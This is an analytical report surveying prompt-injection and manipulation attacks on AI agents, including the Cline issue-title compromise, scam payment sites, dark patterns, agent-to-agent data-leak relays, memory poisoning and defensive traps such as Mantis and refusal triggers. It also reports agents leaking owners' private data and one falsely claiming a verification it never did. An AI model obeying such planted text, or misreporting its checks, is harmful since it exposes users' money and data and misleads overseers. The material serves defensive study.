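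| Theft | A secret key, a $5,000 payment, or a donation through a planted link | Sewani |
| Destruction | Deletion of files or a database, or commands that crash the machine | Google, Sewani, Unit 42 |

The boundaries between categories depend on guesses about motive. One of Sewani's sites contains a false claim that the copyright owner has forbidden any answer about the page, and a request for a poem about corn instead. Sewani classifies this as denial of service by an attacker, but it could as easily be a blogger's joke mocking companies that copy his writing. The text containing the request for a secret key also mentions a hidden "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle, so it may be part of a game.

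Severity ratings have a similar weakness. Unit 42 rates each case by the harm it would cause if it worked, because defenders can rarely see which attempts succeed. A hidden instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical, even though few agents have access to a database and fewer would obey. One of Sewani's ten sites displays its deletion command in plain view.

### Twenty-six models on two fraudulent sites

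Unlike the surveys, Zscaler tested whether real scam pages worked. It built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and ran it in a sealed environment with no real money. Of the 26 models it tried on the fake documentation site, four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The scam worked on four of the 26 models, but this doesn't mean that it succeeds 15 per cent of the time. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so a model that pays on one visit in twenty could have been counted in either group. Three of the four are older models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the easiest target in the 2026 competition. The test had no spending limit, which made it harsher than a careful user's set-up, although only a very low limit would block a $3 purchase.

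The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service that tracks people's cryptocurrency holdings. The fraudster registered DeBank's name under a different domain ending and filled the page with search terms and false metadata. In a hidden block of text, the fraudster told language models that this was the authoritative DeBank site and asked them to rank it first and to leave out the unusual part of the address when they mentioned it.

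For this test, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the agent which addresses it could trust. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other web pages alongside it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when given only the fake. Each model apparently made the mistake in only one of these two conditions. It would be odd for GPT-5.4 to do better with fewer pages to compare, which suggests that chance played some part.

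The result with the official site is more informative because it held across all 26 models. An agent that compares two sites claiming to be DeBank has to resolve the contradiction, while one that sees only the fake has nothing but the fake's own claims to go on. The search poisoning makes it more likely that an agent sees only the fake, since it helps the fake appear where the agent looks first.

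### The Cline compromise

The best-documented case with real victims began with a bug report for Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's maintainers handle bug reports, called issues, in public on the code-hosting site GitHub. On December 21, 2025, they added an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to read and answer new issues. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could trigger this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on its host machine.

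Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the danger, reports in *Clinejection* that the harness copied each issue's title directly into the model's instructions. He tested a title that presented installing an extra package as a routine first step. On a copy of the project, the agent installed the package every time, which ran whatever code the package contained.

The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target in the 2026 competition. The most likely reason it followed the planted instructions here is where they appeared. Contestants hid their instructions in material that the agent looked up during a task, and developers train models to distrust such material. Cline's harness instead put a stranger's words inside the task description, and the request looked harmless.

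The agent's GitHub permissions let it read Cline's code and write on issues, but not change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that published a test version of Cline each night. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache, and when the nightly job loaded them, the attacker's code would run with access to Cline's publishing tokens, the secret keys that authorise a new release. The nightly tokens also worked for ordinary releases.

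Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The staff then began replacing the tokens, but they deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which programmers download software. The registry's management page listed no active tokens, so they thought they had finished. The next day Khan forwarded them an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have credentials that still worked. Cline replied that it had replaced everything.

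On February 17 somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent the user hadn't asked for. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

The attacker acted before Khan's article came out. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue with a planted title from an archive of GitHub activity. Somebody had opened it in late January, copying the wording from tests that Khan had left in a public repository. The same account had just probed a repository that another company had set up for people who hunt security flaws for rewards. Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably such a hunter giving a demonstration. The attacker's scripts have disappeared, so the link between that issue and the stolen token is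 inferred, but it fits the suspicious failures that Khan noticed in Cline's nightly job between January 31 and February 3.

Nobody has published a count of affected machines. The usual figure, about 4,000 downloads of the bad version, comes from Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026). One machine can download a package repeatedly, and automated build systems and security scanners download packages too. The headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) nevertheless presents the figure as a count of machines. Microsoft, which could see some installations directly, reported only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

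Accounts also differ on how much harm the release did. Rizwan says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody accessed users' data. Likhith says that installing it secretly is dangerous because it runs in the background with wide access to the machine and remains after the user removes Cline. He also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected versions before late January, and the attacker's script fetched the latest version. Plate (2026), of the security firm Endor Labs, considers the overall impact low, which seems right for what happened.

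The access allowed a far more serious attack than the one that took place. Cline's extension for code editors had passed five million installations, and until February 9 an attacker could also have obtained the tokens for publishing it. A criminal could then have sent password-stealing software to everyone whose copy updated automatically, whether or not they ran an agent that read the planted title.

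Cline had removed nearly every obstacle that stops planted text elsewhere. The agent read each new issue automatically, so the attacker didn't have to attract it. No person checked the title before the agent acted, so the attacker didn't have to hide anything. The agent could run any command, and the shared cache gave it a route to something valuable. Ordinary human mistakes also contributed, since replying promptly to Khan or deleting the right token would have prevented the February release.

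### Crude text and organised campaigns

Google describes most of what it found as unsophisticated. It saw mainly individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, and few signs of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Khodayari and colleagues' tests are consistent with this, as text collected from the web achieved at most 8 per cent compliance. That is lower than the rate for the purpose-written instructions in Verma and Yadav's test, though the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

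Sewani draws a more alarming conclusion: he found the same template on more than one site and infers "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Shared wording is weak evidence for that, because people copy jokes and anti-scraping tricks from one another without being organised. In the data of Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates account for 95 per cent of all instances, and one of the most widespread, found on more than 1,000 hosts, is merely an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase forever. Sewani also writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but he identifies no agent that carried one out. Forcepoint, like Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks.

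Pages whose parts serve a single plan are better evidence of organisation. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an automated reviewer approve it. The page contained 24 injection attempts, using invisible type, encoded text and several languages, so that one might get through if a filter caught the others. Google found promotional text that an automated marketing tool had apparently generated. Zscaler traced the payment scam it reported to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site, on subjects from restaurant bookings to visa applications.

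These are real campaigns, run by people who already knew how to manipulate search engines and advertising. Planting text for agents adds little to their costs, so they can profit even if it rarely works. There is still no public proof that it has worked for them. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such text fooling an advertising checker in actual use, and Zscaler's four payments happened in its own laboratory.

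Crude wording doesn't mean an attempt is harmless. The issue title that Bargury recovered was a visible request in ordinary language, copied from someone else's tests. It would have been among the less sophisticated examples in any of these surveys, yet it probably led to the theft of a publishing token. It would also have been very hard to find in an archive of monthly snapshots, because the attacker closed the issue and changed its title about five minutes after opening it.

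## Pages, people and other agents that mislead without giving orders

The planted issue title in the Cline case was a request, and a filter can look for requests. Other misleading content contains no request: a shop page with the insurance box already ticked, a fake review, a false entry in an agent's notes, or a customer's story about why he can pay only half the price. An agent that ignored every planted instruction would still have to decide how to respond to these, because its job is to read pages and deal with people.

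Dark patterns, which are interface designs that push a visitor into a choice that suits the site's owner, are also common. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer agencies abroad, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76 per cent of the websites and apps it examined. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on roughly one archived page in 124,000. The two samples are too different for a precise comparison, but a shopping agent will clearly meet far more dark patterns than planted instructions. Most designers of dark patterns had only people in mind.

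### Six kinds of dark pattern

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2026), in *DECEPTICON*, built 700 web tasks that each contain a dark pattern. They copied 100 from live websites and used language models to generate the rest, keeping 600 after human reviewers rejected almost 70 per cent of the candidates. In one example, the user wants a bouquet for under $30 and the site has already selected premium shipping. The agent can always finish the task while avoiding the dark pattern, and it has 15 steps to do so.

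The team tested six agents, with ten attempts at each task, and gave the same tasks to 200 people without warning them. The table shows how often each kind of dark pattern worked on the generated sites, with the range across the six agents.

| Dark pattern | How it works | Success against agents | Success against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Adds a cost or a product without asking | 50.0–86.2% | 54.5% |
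| Urgency | Invents a deadline or a shortage | 50.0–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Misdirection | Obscures one option with colour, guilt or tangled wording | 47.4–65.6% | 23.3% |
| Social proof | Displays doubtful reviews or crowds of other buyers | 60.0–94.1% | 17.7% |
| Obstruction | Puts extra steps in the way of a choice such as cancelling | 85.7–100% | 44.0% |
| Forced action | Presents an avoidable step, such as opening an account, as compulsory | 45.5–72.2% | 33.8% |

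Overall, the dark patterns worked on agents in 59.6 to 78.5 per cent of attempts and on people in 31.0 per cent. The tasks copied from live sites gave similar results, at 55.0 to 71.4 per cent for agents and 33.4 per cent for people. When Cuvin and colleagues removed the dark patterns from the generated sites, every agent completed at least 98.7 per cent of the tasks, so a general inability to do the tasks doesn't explain the failures.

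People and agents differed most on social proof, such as a claim that thousands of others are buying the same item. People who have shopped online for a few years have learned to discount these claims, while the agents mostly took them as evidence. The best agent did slightly better than people on sneaking, where a site silently adds an item to the basket, so people have no familiar trick to recognise.

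### Agents that finish the job fall for more

Ersoy and colleagues built four websites (a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site) with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on separately. They ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, through 88 scenarios with one dark pattern each. The dark patterns worked 41 per cent of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 12.1 per cent for Agent-E to 72.3 per cent for Skyvern.

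All six agents used the same model, so their harnesses must account for most of that range. Cuvin and colleagues had concluded that the underlying model matters more than the harness. The two findings differ partly because all the agents that Cuvin and colleagues tested could do the tasks, whereas several of those that Ersoy and colleagues tested could not. Agent-E both failed the task and missed the dark pattern in 66.3 per cent of its runs. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 such runs by the weaker agents and found that most had stalled, got stuck in loops or given up before the dark pattern could take effect.

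Among completed tasks, the dark pattern worked on Skyvern about 72 per cent of the time and on Agent-E about 28 per cent, so task failure doesn't explain the whole gap between them. Agent-E may, however, have completed easier tasks.

An agent also has to understand a dark pattern before it can fall for it. When the researchers altered a subscription pop-up, for example by replacing the words on its buttons with pictures of words, the three better agents completed fewer tasks and, in most cases, fell for the pop-up as often as before or less often. Adding obstacles made agents more likely to fall for a dark pattern. The agent BrowserUse ignored a request for donations on a news page when that was the only dark pattern, but clicked on it when three pop-ups were also present. Unlike a person, it could press buttons behind an open pop-up, and it seemed to lose track of what it was doing.

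### Longer reasoning does not reliably help

Cuvin and colleagues report that dark patterns worked more often on more capable models. They tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and the patterns worked about 40 per cent of the time on the smallest and 73.7 per cent on the largest. When they raised the limit on Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning before acting from 256 tokens (fragments of words) to 16,384, the rate rose from about 38 per cent to 71.2 per cent. The rate for OpenAI's o3 stayed between 67 and 70 per cent whatever its reasoning effort.

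Much of the increase may arise because weaker agents often fail at the task without triggering the dark pattern. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7 per cent of its tasks, so at least 44 per cent of its runs must have ended this way. So did at least 45 per cent of Gemini's runs with the shortest reasoning limit. It is fairer to compare models that could all do the tasks on clean sites. Among these, GPT-5 fell for dark patterns somewhat less often than the older GPT-4o, at 70.8 against 78.5 per cent. There is therefore good evidence that capability gives little protection, at least for models released up to 2025, but weaker evidence that it makes agents more susceptible.

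Still, one of their examples shows how extra reasoning can backfire. The user asked for the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged the agent to buy one model before stocks ran out. With the short limit, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and later picked another product. With the long limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of quality and bought the advertised model. Other agents recognised a trick and still made the wrong choice. One identified a double negative in a privacy question as deceptive and worked out its meaning, but chose the answer that allowed data sharing.

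Warnings help somewhat. Adding a description of dark patterns to the agent's instructions cut the patterns' success by 12 per cent on average, and having a separate model point out the suspicious element cut it by 28.6 per cent. When Ersoy and colleagues added step-by-step advice on avoiding the particular dark pattern, the pattern still worked 43.0 per cent of the time, although they tried this in only two scenarios.

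### A market where the fastest seller wins

In a conversation, the trap setter can tailor lies to the agent. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants and contractors. They let a dishonest business put fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about rivals in its description. For comparison, they also tried two planted instructions, one plain and one worded as an emergency.

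Here the stronger models did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though the emergency version had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, obeyed the planted instructions and often sent every payment to the cheat. Fake awards and reviews worked especially well on the two small models.

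A seller could exploit every model without lying, by replying first. Buyers' agents chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. Even Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A restaurant with poor food could therefore win many orders by replying quickly, and no filter would flag its messages.

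Giving agents more businesses to choose from didn't help either. The researchers measured consumer welfare, the value of what customers got minus what they paid. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, the least affected model. It fell by 44 per cent with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the extra businesses. The researchers suspect that less suitable businesses filled up the context and made some of the early offers that agents were quick to accept.

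### Absurd excuses for a low price

Training data already includes ordinary sales pressure, so Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft looked for arguments that no salesman would try. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (2026), they had a language model derive about 12 bargaining tactics from each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from Soviet history to neural networks. In one of the roughly 30,000 results, the buyer cites an invented treaty that caps the price of coffee. In another, he claims that his payment software is mathematically unable to pay more.

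In the test, a seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each and a buyer valued at $8 each, so any price in between left both better off. A sale below $4 counted as a loss for the seller. When GPT-5.1 negotiated against itself 1,000 times with no special tactics, neither side ever made a loss. Huang and colleagues report that against the odd tactics, GPT-5.1 sold at a loss in 0.5 per cent of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 per cent and Qwen3-4B in 17.1 per cent.

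Huang and colleagues write that these tactics "consistently compromised even frontier models", which is too strong for a rate of one in 200. GPT-5.1's clean record over 1,000 rounds without the tactics also doesn't prove that it never loses without them. If its true loss rate were 0.1 per cent, it would still have about a 37 per cent chance of completing those rounds without a loss. They give no figure for Qwen3-4B without the tactics, so part of its 17.1 per cent may be due to bad bargaining. The greater danger is that tactics are easy to generate, so a fraudster could try thousands on a copy of the seller's model and keep the few that worked. How often a successful tactic would work again is unknown.

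### When the stranger is another agent

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, sent private messages and handled money. In its most widely repeated result, an agent received a message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, and pass the message on to another agent.

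The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each leaked data. It then came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for. Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages spread through more than 100 agents, but that is the number of agents on the whole platform, and the original report supports only six.

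In a subtler attack, the victim never saw the attacker's instruction. The attacker told one agent that it was the "onboarding buddy" of a second agent and should report back on that agent's set-up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, and over five messages the second disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. A filter on the second agent's inbox would not have found any text written by the attacker.

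In another experiment, the attacker ran three accounts with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. Many agents complied, believing they had checked carefully. One summarised its private conversations with five contacts. Others refused, and one said that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research presents all of these as case studies and gives no success rates.

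### False notes that come back later

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the harness has to store whatever the agent should remember. Some of this is text that the harness puts into the context every time, such as instructions and the user's preferences. The rest is usually a searchable collection of notes or company documents. The harness converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new task, and adds the closest matches to the context.

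Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile text into a store that an agent searches for information. The attack works only if the agent or an editor saves the text, the search returns it at the right moment, and the model treats it as true. The search helps the attacker because it returns only a handful of passages, so a false document written to resemble one likely question has to outrank the true passages only on that question, however large the store is. This is why a few false documents were enough in the study by Zou and colleagues that Franklin and colleagues cite in their taxonomy.

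A misleading web page affects an agent while the agent is reading it, but a false note can mislead the agent again whenever the harness recalls it. If the harness recalls a note in a fraction *r* of later tasks, and the note misleads the agent with probability *q* each time, the expected number of failures over *n* tasks is *n* × *r* × *q*. A note that is recalled in one task in ten and misleads the agent half the time would cause about ten failures in the next 200 tasks. Removing the original page does not prevent these failures. If the agent summarised the page in its own words, the note may no longer show that the information came from a stranger.

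An attacker's text is worse when it gets into an agent's standing instructions, because the harness loads it every time. In the fake audit, one agent used a function that added the attacker's words to its standing instructions without its owner's knowledge. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *ClawWorm* that configuration also persists on OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on other people's machines. They counted more than 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw and built a self-replicating attack on it that starts with one message and then spreads without further help.

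A shared forum can serve as a memory for many agents at once. In the Microsoft experiment, the attacker got one agent to post a false warning about another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it, and some commenters invented further evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. Anyone who consulted the forum afterwards would have found a long discussion that appeared to confirm the warning. The experiment did not measure how many agents later acted on it.

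The same process can also spread caution. After the attacks prompted discussion, one agent wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before.

### Where an agent can check

In Zscaler's test, all 26 models rejected a fake site when they also had the official one. A second source can expose a deception that longer reasoning about a single misleading page cannot, and agents can check many dark patterns in a similar way. A shop can't change the user's request, so an agent that compares the final basket with that request line by line should find an added warranty. An agent can look up a claimed restaurant award in the guide that gives it. The platform's message records could have shown whether the accused agent had done what the others alleged.

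The check has to use a source that the attacker doesn't control. The victims of the fake audit sought confirmation, but from people the attacker had chosen. An agent's claim that it has checked isn't enough either. One victim reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system's logs showed that it hadn't.

An agent can't check some claims against an independent source. A seller can't inspect a buyer's payment software, for example, but a fixed limit can protect it anyway. If the harness had refused any sale below $4 a bean, the seller in the coffee test could not have lost money, whatever it was told. Such a limit works only when the owner knows in advance what a bad deal looks like, so it is little help to an agent choosing the best air fryer on a site where the seller wrote the reviews.

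## Planted text that stops or diverts an attacking agent

A company controls most of what an attacking agent reads on the company's network, so it can plant false statements in logs, settings and file names. The agent has few outside sources to check them against. Researchers began testing this in 2024, when agents could break into only fairly easy practice machines. The researchers' methods mostly relied on the agent obeying or believing the planted text. Refusal triggers, which became widely known in 2026, can work even if the agent does neither.

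### A message in a service banner

One of the first tests of planted text was Heckel's (2024) master's dissertation at Cambridge, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*. Heckel noted that an attacking agent usually starts by scanning a network for services, and that many services announce their name and version in a short text called a banner. Heckel placed a honeypot next to a vulnerable machine and put a message in the honeypot's banner, which the scanner copied into the agent's context.

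Heckel tried three messages. One warned the agent to stop because its actions were wrong, and another gave it a direct command. The third falsely claimed that the target machine had a known flaw and offered a script to exploit it. Running the script would have given the defender access to the agent's own machine. Heckel tested each message three times on each of three models, then repeated the trials after warning the agents that scan results might contain planted instructions.

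| Message in the banner | Worked on unwarned agents | Worked on warned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to stop | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Direct command | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Fake attack script | 6.5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The half point comes from Heckel's own scoring. When warned, GPT-4o always ignored the direct command but still ran the fake script every time. Llama 3 405B often stopped to read the script and used up its permitted steps before running it.

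Three trials per model are too few to establish a rate, but moral appeals clearly did much worse than the other messages, probably because the agents had already accepted the job. None of the large models had refused to attack after its instructions described it as an expert in cyber operations.

### Mantis

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024, *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*) built Mantis, a defence system that runs decoy services alongside a machine's real ones. A decoy might be a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with an obvious database flaw. It sends its main planted text only after a visitor has exploited its flaw, so an ordinary visitor is unlikely to receive it. The delay also helps because the researchers found that agents were easier to steer after making some progress.

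The planted text tells the agent that it has almost succeeded and gives it a supposed next step. This message worked better than the familiar order to ignore all previous instructions. Control codes hide the text from anyone looking at a terminal, but the model still receives it.

In counterattack mode, the next step is for the agent to download and run a file that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Telling the agent directly to open a connection giving the defender control was unreliable, because models often recognised the instruction as malicious, but they ran the downloaded file without inspecting it. The law limits this kind of counterattack, as a later section explains.

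In its other mode, a tarpit, Mantis plants text that sends the agent to a fake file server that supposedly holds the data it needs. Whenever the agent opens a folder, Mantis generates more folders with tempting names and repeats the instruction to keep looking. The folders never run out, and the researchers never saw an agent turn back. Mantis can list thousands of folders at each level, and because providers charge by the amount of text a model processes, longer lists use up the attacker's budget faster.

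Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attacking agents, mainly running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten runs of each set-up. Mantis achieved the defender's goal in about 95 per cent of runs, and the agents broke into the real machine in fewer than 3 per cent. Without Mantis, they succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of runs. In tarpit mode, the defender won if the agent was still in the tarpit at the 30-round limit, so the test did not measure whether agents would stay there longer.

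All three practice machines were very easy to break into. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this made the test harder for Mantis, since the agent could quickly find the real flaw instead of the decoy. That is fair, and the easy targets also rule out the agents' own incompetence as an explanation for the result. The larger limitation is that the models are old. Mantis depends on prompt injection, which newer models resist much better, so its 95 per cent figure may not apply to current agents.

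### Fifteen ways to mislead an agent

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky proposed similar defences in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (2024). Their fuller study, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (USENIX Security, 2025), groups 15 techniques into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the defender plants |
|---|---|
| Mislead perception | A false log entry that all known flaws are fixed |
| Divert attention | Wrong version numbers, or a trail of tempting files that leads away from the target |
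| Specialised lures | Links and passwords that a skilled person would recognise as bait |
| Model corruption | Long lists of false leads, or files that refer to one another in a circle |
| Role manipulation | Text on a forbidden subject, or new orders |
| Forced code execution | A script that raises an alarm, wastes computing time or runs on the attacker's machine |

Of the 15 techniques, only giving new orders requires prompt injection, and 11 rely on false information. In one small experiment, the researchers gave an agent access to a file server where one folder contained 250 others, nested one inside the next. In 20 trials, the agent consistently went down to the last folder. In another experiment, three files formed a loop, each giving the next as the location of the password. GPT-4o identified the loop but kept rereading the files to double-check. After three cycles it began to make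 up hidden files, and after eight it made up passwords.

In the main test, the team planted 249 texts in 17 kinds of places, such as file names and web pages, and showed the results to agents using four models. The techniques succeeded 55 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model. However, the team counted false information as successful once it entered the agent's notes, even though an agent can note a false lead and still find the real one.

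A test of complete attacks on 11 practice machines is more informative. The team planted ten texts on each machine and ran PentestGPT, an attacking agent, with GPT-4o. The agent did not get in on any of its three attempts at each machine. The team reports this as a 100 per cent success rate for the defence. But the agent also failed every time on four of the machines when they had no planted text, so the result, though still impressive, rests on the other seven machines and one agent.

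An attacker can warn an agent about these tricks. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described the techniques in GPT-4o's instructions, the planted texts' success rate fell from 83.9 to 1.0 per cent. But the agent then also rejected 94 per cent of harmless material, which made it nearly useless for attacks.

### How a refusal trigger halts a run

One of the 15 techniques was an early version of the refusal trigger, which is text that a defender plants where only an intruder is likely to read it. Developers train models to decline requests on certain dangerous subjects, and many providers also use separate filters to check the text that customers send. A refusal trigger can set off the model's refusal or the provider's filters.

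Suppose the text is in a fake password in a company's cloud account. The attack then stops as follows:

1. The agent searches the account for passwords and reads the fake one.
2. The decoy alerts the defender that someone has read it.
3. The harness adds the planted text to the agent's context and sends the context to the model for its next action.
4. The provider's filter blocks the request, or the model reads the text and refuses to continue.
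5. The harness receives an error or a refusal where it expected a command, and the run halts.

Retrying may not help, because the planted text is still in the context. The alert doesn't depend on the model's response, so the defender learns of the intrusion even if the agent carries on.

Malware authors used the same trick earlier. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Socket on malicious software packages that contain text meant to make AI analysis tools refuse to examine them. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues published tests of such text as a defense in August 2025, although Tracebit believes it was the first to use it that way.

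### Why the agent doesn't have to obey

A planted order to stop works only if the model follows it, but a refusal trigger can work if the model or the filter merely recognises the subject. A filter that blocks text about dangerous germs does so regardless of who wrote the text or whether it is an order. Providers' safety mechanisms blocked Hugging Face's investigators for the same reason.

Training a model to resist planted instructions doesn't necessarily remove its sensitivity to forbidden subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely gave way to Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, yet in Tracebit's experiment it never gained administrator access when a refusal trigger was present.

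The wording still matters. In tests by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues on GPT-4o, text on forbidden subjects worked about 33 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent when phrased as a prompt injection. Tracebit also often got better results by adding standard injection techniques, such as false urgency. Such phrasing probably helps because the model takes the text as a request rather than as part of a file's contents. As models get better at telling requests from file contents, they may refuse less often, though a provider's filter could still block the text. Neither study reports how many halts came from the filter rather than the model, so it is hard to predict how long the method will keep working.

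### Tracebit's experiment

Tracebit wanted to stop attacks because its alerts gave defenders so little time. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in an earlier study of ten models, the best agents took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and decoys gave the defender a head start of about eight minutes.

Text that makes a model refuse when the model sees it alone often fails during an attack, when the context already holds tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit therefore tested candidate texts on agents doing routine tasks in a small simulated cloud account, and discarded most of the texts. Text on dangerous biology worked best on the leading Western models, and text in Chinese on politically sensitive subjects worked best on Chinese models. Tracebit largely avoided text about hacking, because an agent that had got far enough to find the planted text had already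 shown it was willing to hack.

The main test used an account on Amazon's cloud with about 300 resources, such as databases and stored files, and enough security mistakes to open ten attack paths. Each agent started with a low-privilege key and instructions to act as an authorised tester, explore fully, avoid destructive actions and do as much as it could, with stealth where possible. Some runs had no decoys. In the others, Tracebit added one fake secret containing a refusal trigger. Tracebit scored 152 runs across five models.

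| Attacking agent's result | No decoys | With a refusal trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

The trigger's effect varied by model. With the trigger, the share of runs in which Opus 4.8 gained administrator access fell from 93 per cent to zero, and GLM 5.2's share fell from 64 to 6 per cent. The share of runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro completed at least one attack path fell from 90 per cent to zero. The trigger was weaker against DeepSeek 4 Pro, whose share of runs with a completed path fell from 100 to 13 per cent, and weakest against Kimi K2.6, whose share fell from 80 to 22 per cent.

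The zero for Opus 4.8 refers only to administrator access. On the broader measure of completing any path, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi average about 12 per cent, and the figure for all five models is 15 per cent. If each model had a similar number of runs, Opus and GLM together must have completed a path in roughly a fifth of their runs. Tracebit says this can happen because an agent may finish a minor attack before it reaches the trigger. Serious attacks took more exploration, so the agent nearly always reached the trigger before finishing one. Every run that completed a path also set off an alert.

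### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the refusal trigger from the effect of the fake secret that contained it. Runs without the trigger had no fake secret either, so part of the difference could have come from the agent wasting time on the secret in the other runs. A better comparison would have used the same fake secret with harmless text in it.

Later evidence suggests that the decoy contributed little. In the baseline of Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), every agent had an account with ordinary decoys, and 70 of 71 runs still reached an objective. Fixed lures also left exploitation unchanged in another experiment, covered in the next section. The planted text therefore probably caused most of the drop in July, though this isn't proof, because Tracebit's two studies used partly different models and objectives. The October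 study didn't retest refusal triggers, and it excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a provider's block.

The sample is also small, with an average of about 15 runs per model in each of the two conditions. If Opus 4.8 never gained administrator access in 15 runs with the trigger, its true rate of gaining it could still be nearly 20 per cent. But the average drop across the five models is too large to be chance.

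Tracebit now offers refusal triggers to its customers, so it has an interest in the result. It chose the texts, built the account and scored the runs, and no independent group appears to have repeated the test. But it has published its triggers, so other researchers could check whether they stop a given model.

The choice of models leaves a larger gap. Tracebit hadn't tested any OpenAI models because it was still arranging permission to use them for attacks. Anthropic's permission covered Opus but not its stronger models, and the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 prevented testing. Tracebit also left out uncensored models, whose trained refusals have been removed.

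### Attackers without guardrails

The security writer Bruce Schneier publicised Mantis in *Prompt Injection Defenses Against LLM Cyberattacks* (2024). In *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026), he writes that Tracebit's method seems to work, but only on agents with guardrails. He expects more attackers to use models without guardrails as people run more models on their own machines.

Attackers may not need an uncensored model. Tracebit tested the Chinese models as Chinese providers were running them, with whatever filters those providers apply. Anyone can download several of these models and run them without the filters. Tracebit didn't measure how much of the effect came from the models themselves, so it's unclear how much would remain without the filters.

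Tracebit expects attackers to adapt. Celos, a commenter on Schneier's post, predicts that the method will be "very short-lived", because attackers will see that their agents have stopped, read the logs and add filters. Tracebit's published texts would be easy to filter out. New texts would be harder to catch, but defenders would have to find them, and Tracebit had to discard most of its candidates. An attacker could also have a second, uncensored model screen everything before the main model reads it, though this would take extra time and money.

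Even so, refusal triggers can be worth using against attackers who haven't adapted. Many criminals use commercial models because they are convenient and capable, and planting text takes almost no effort. Another commenter, KC, posted an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 pointing out that a decoy's alert still works against a model with no guardrails. A defender who adds a refusal trigger to an existing decoy therefore keeps the alert and may also stop the attack.

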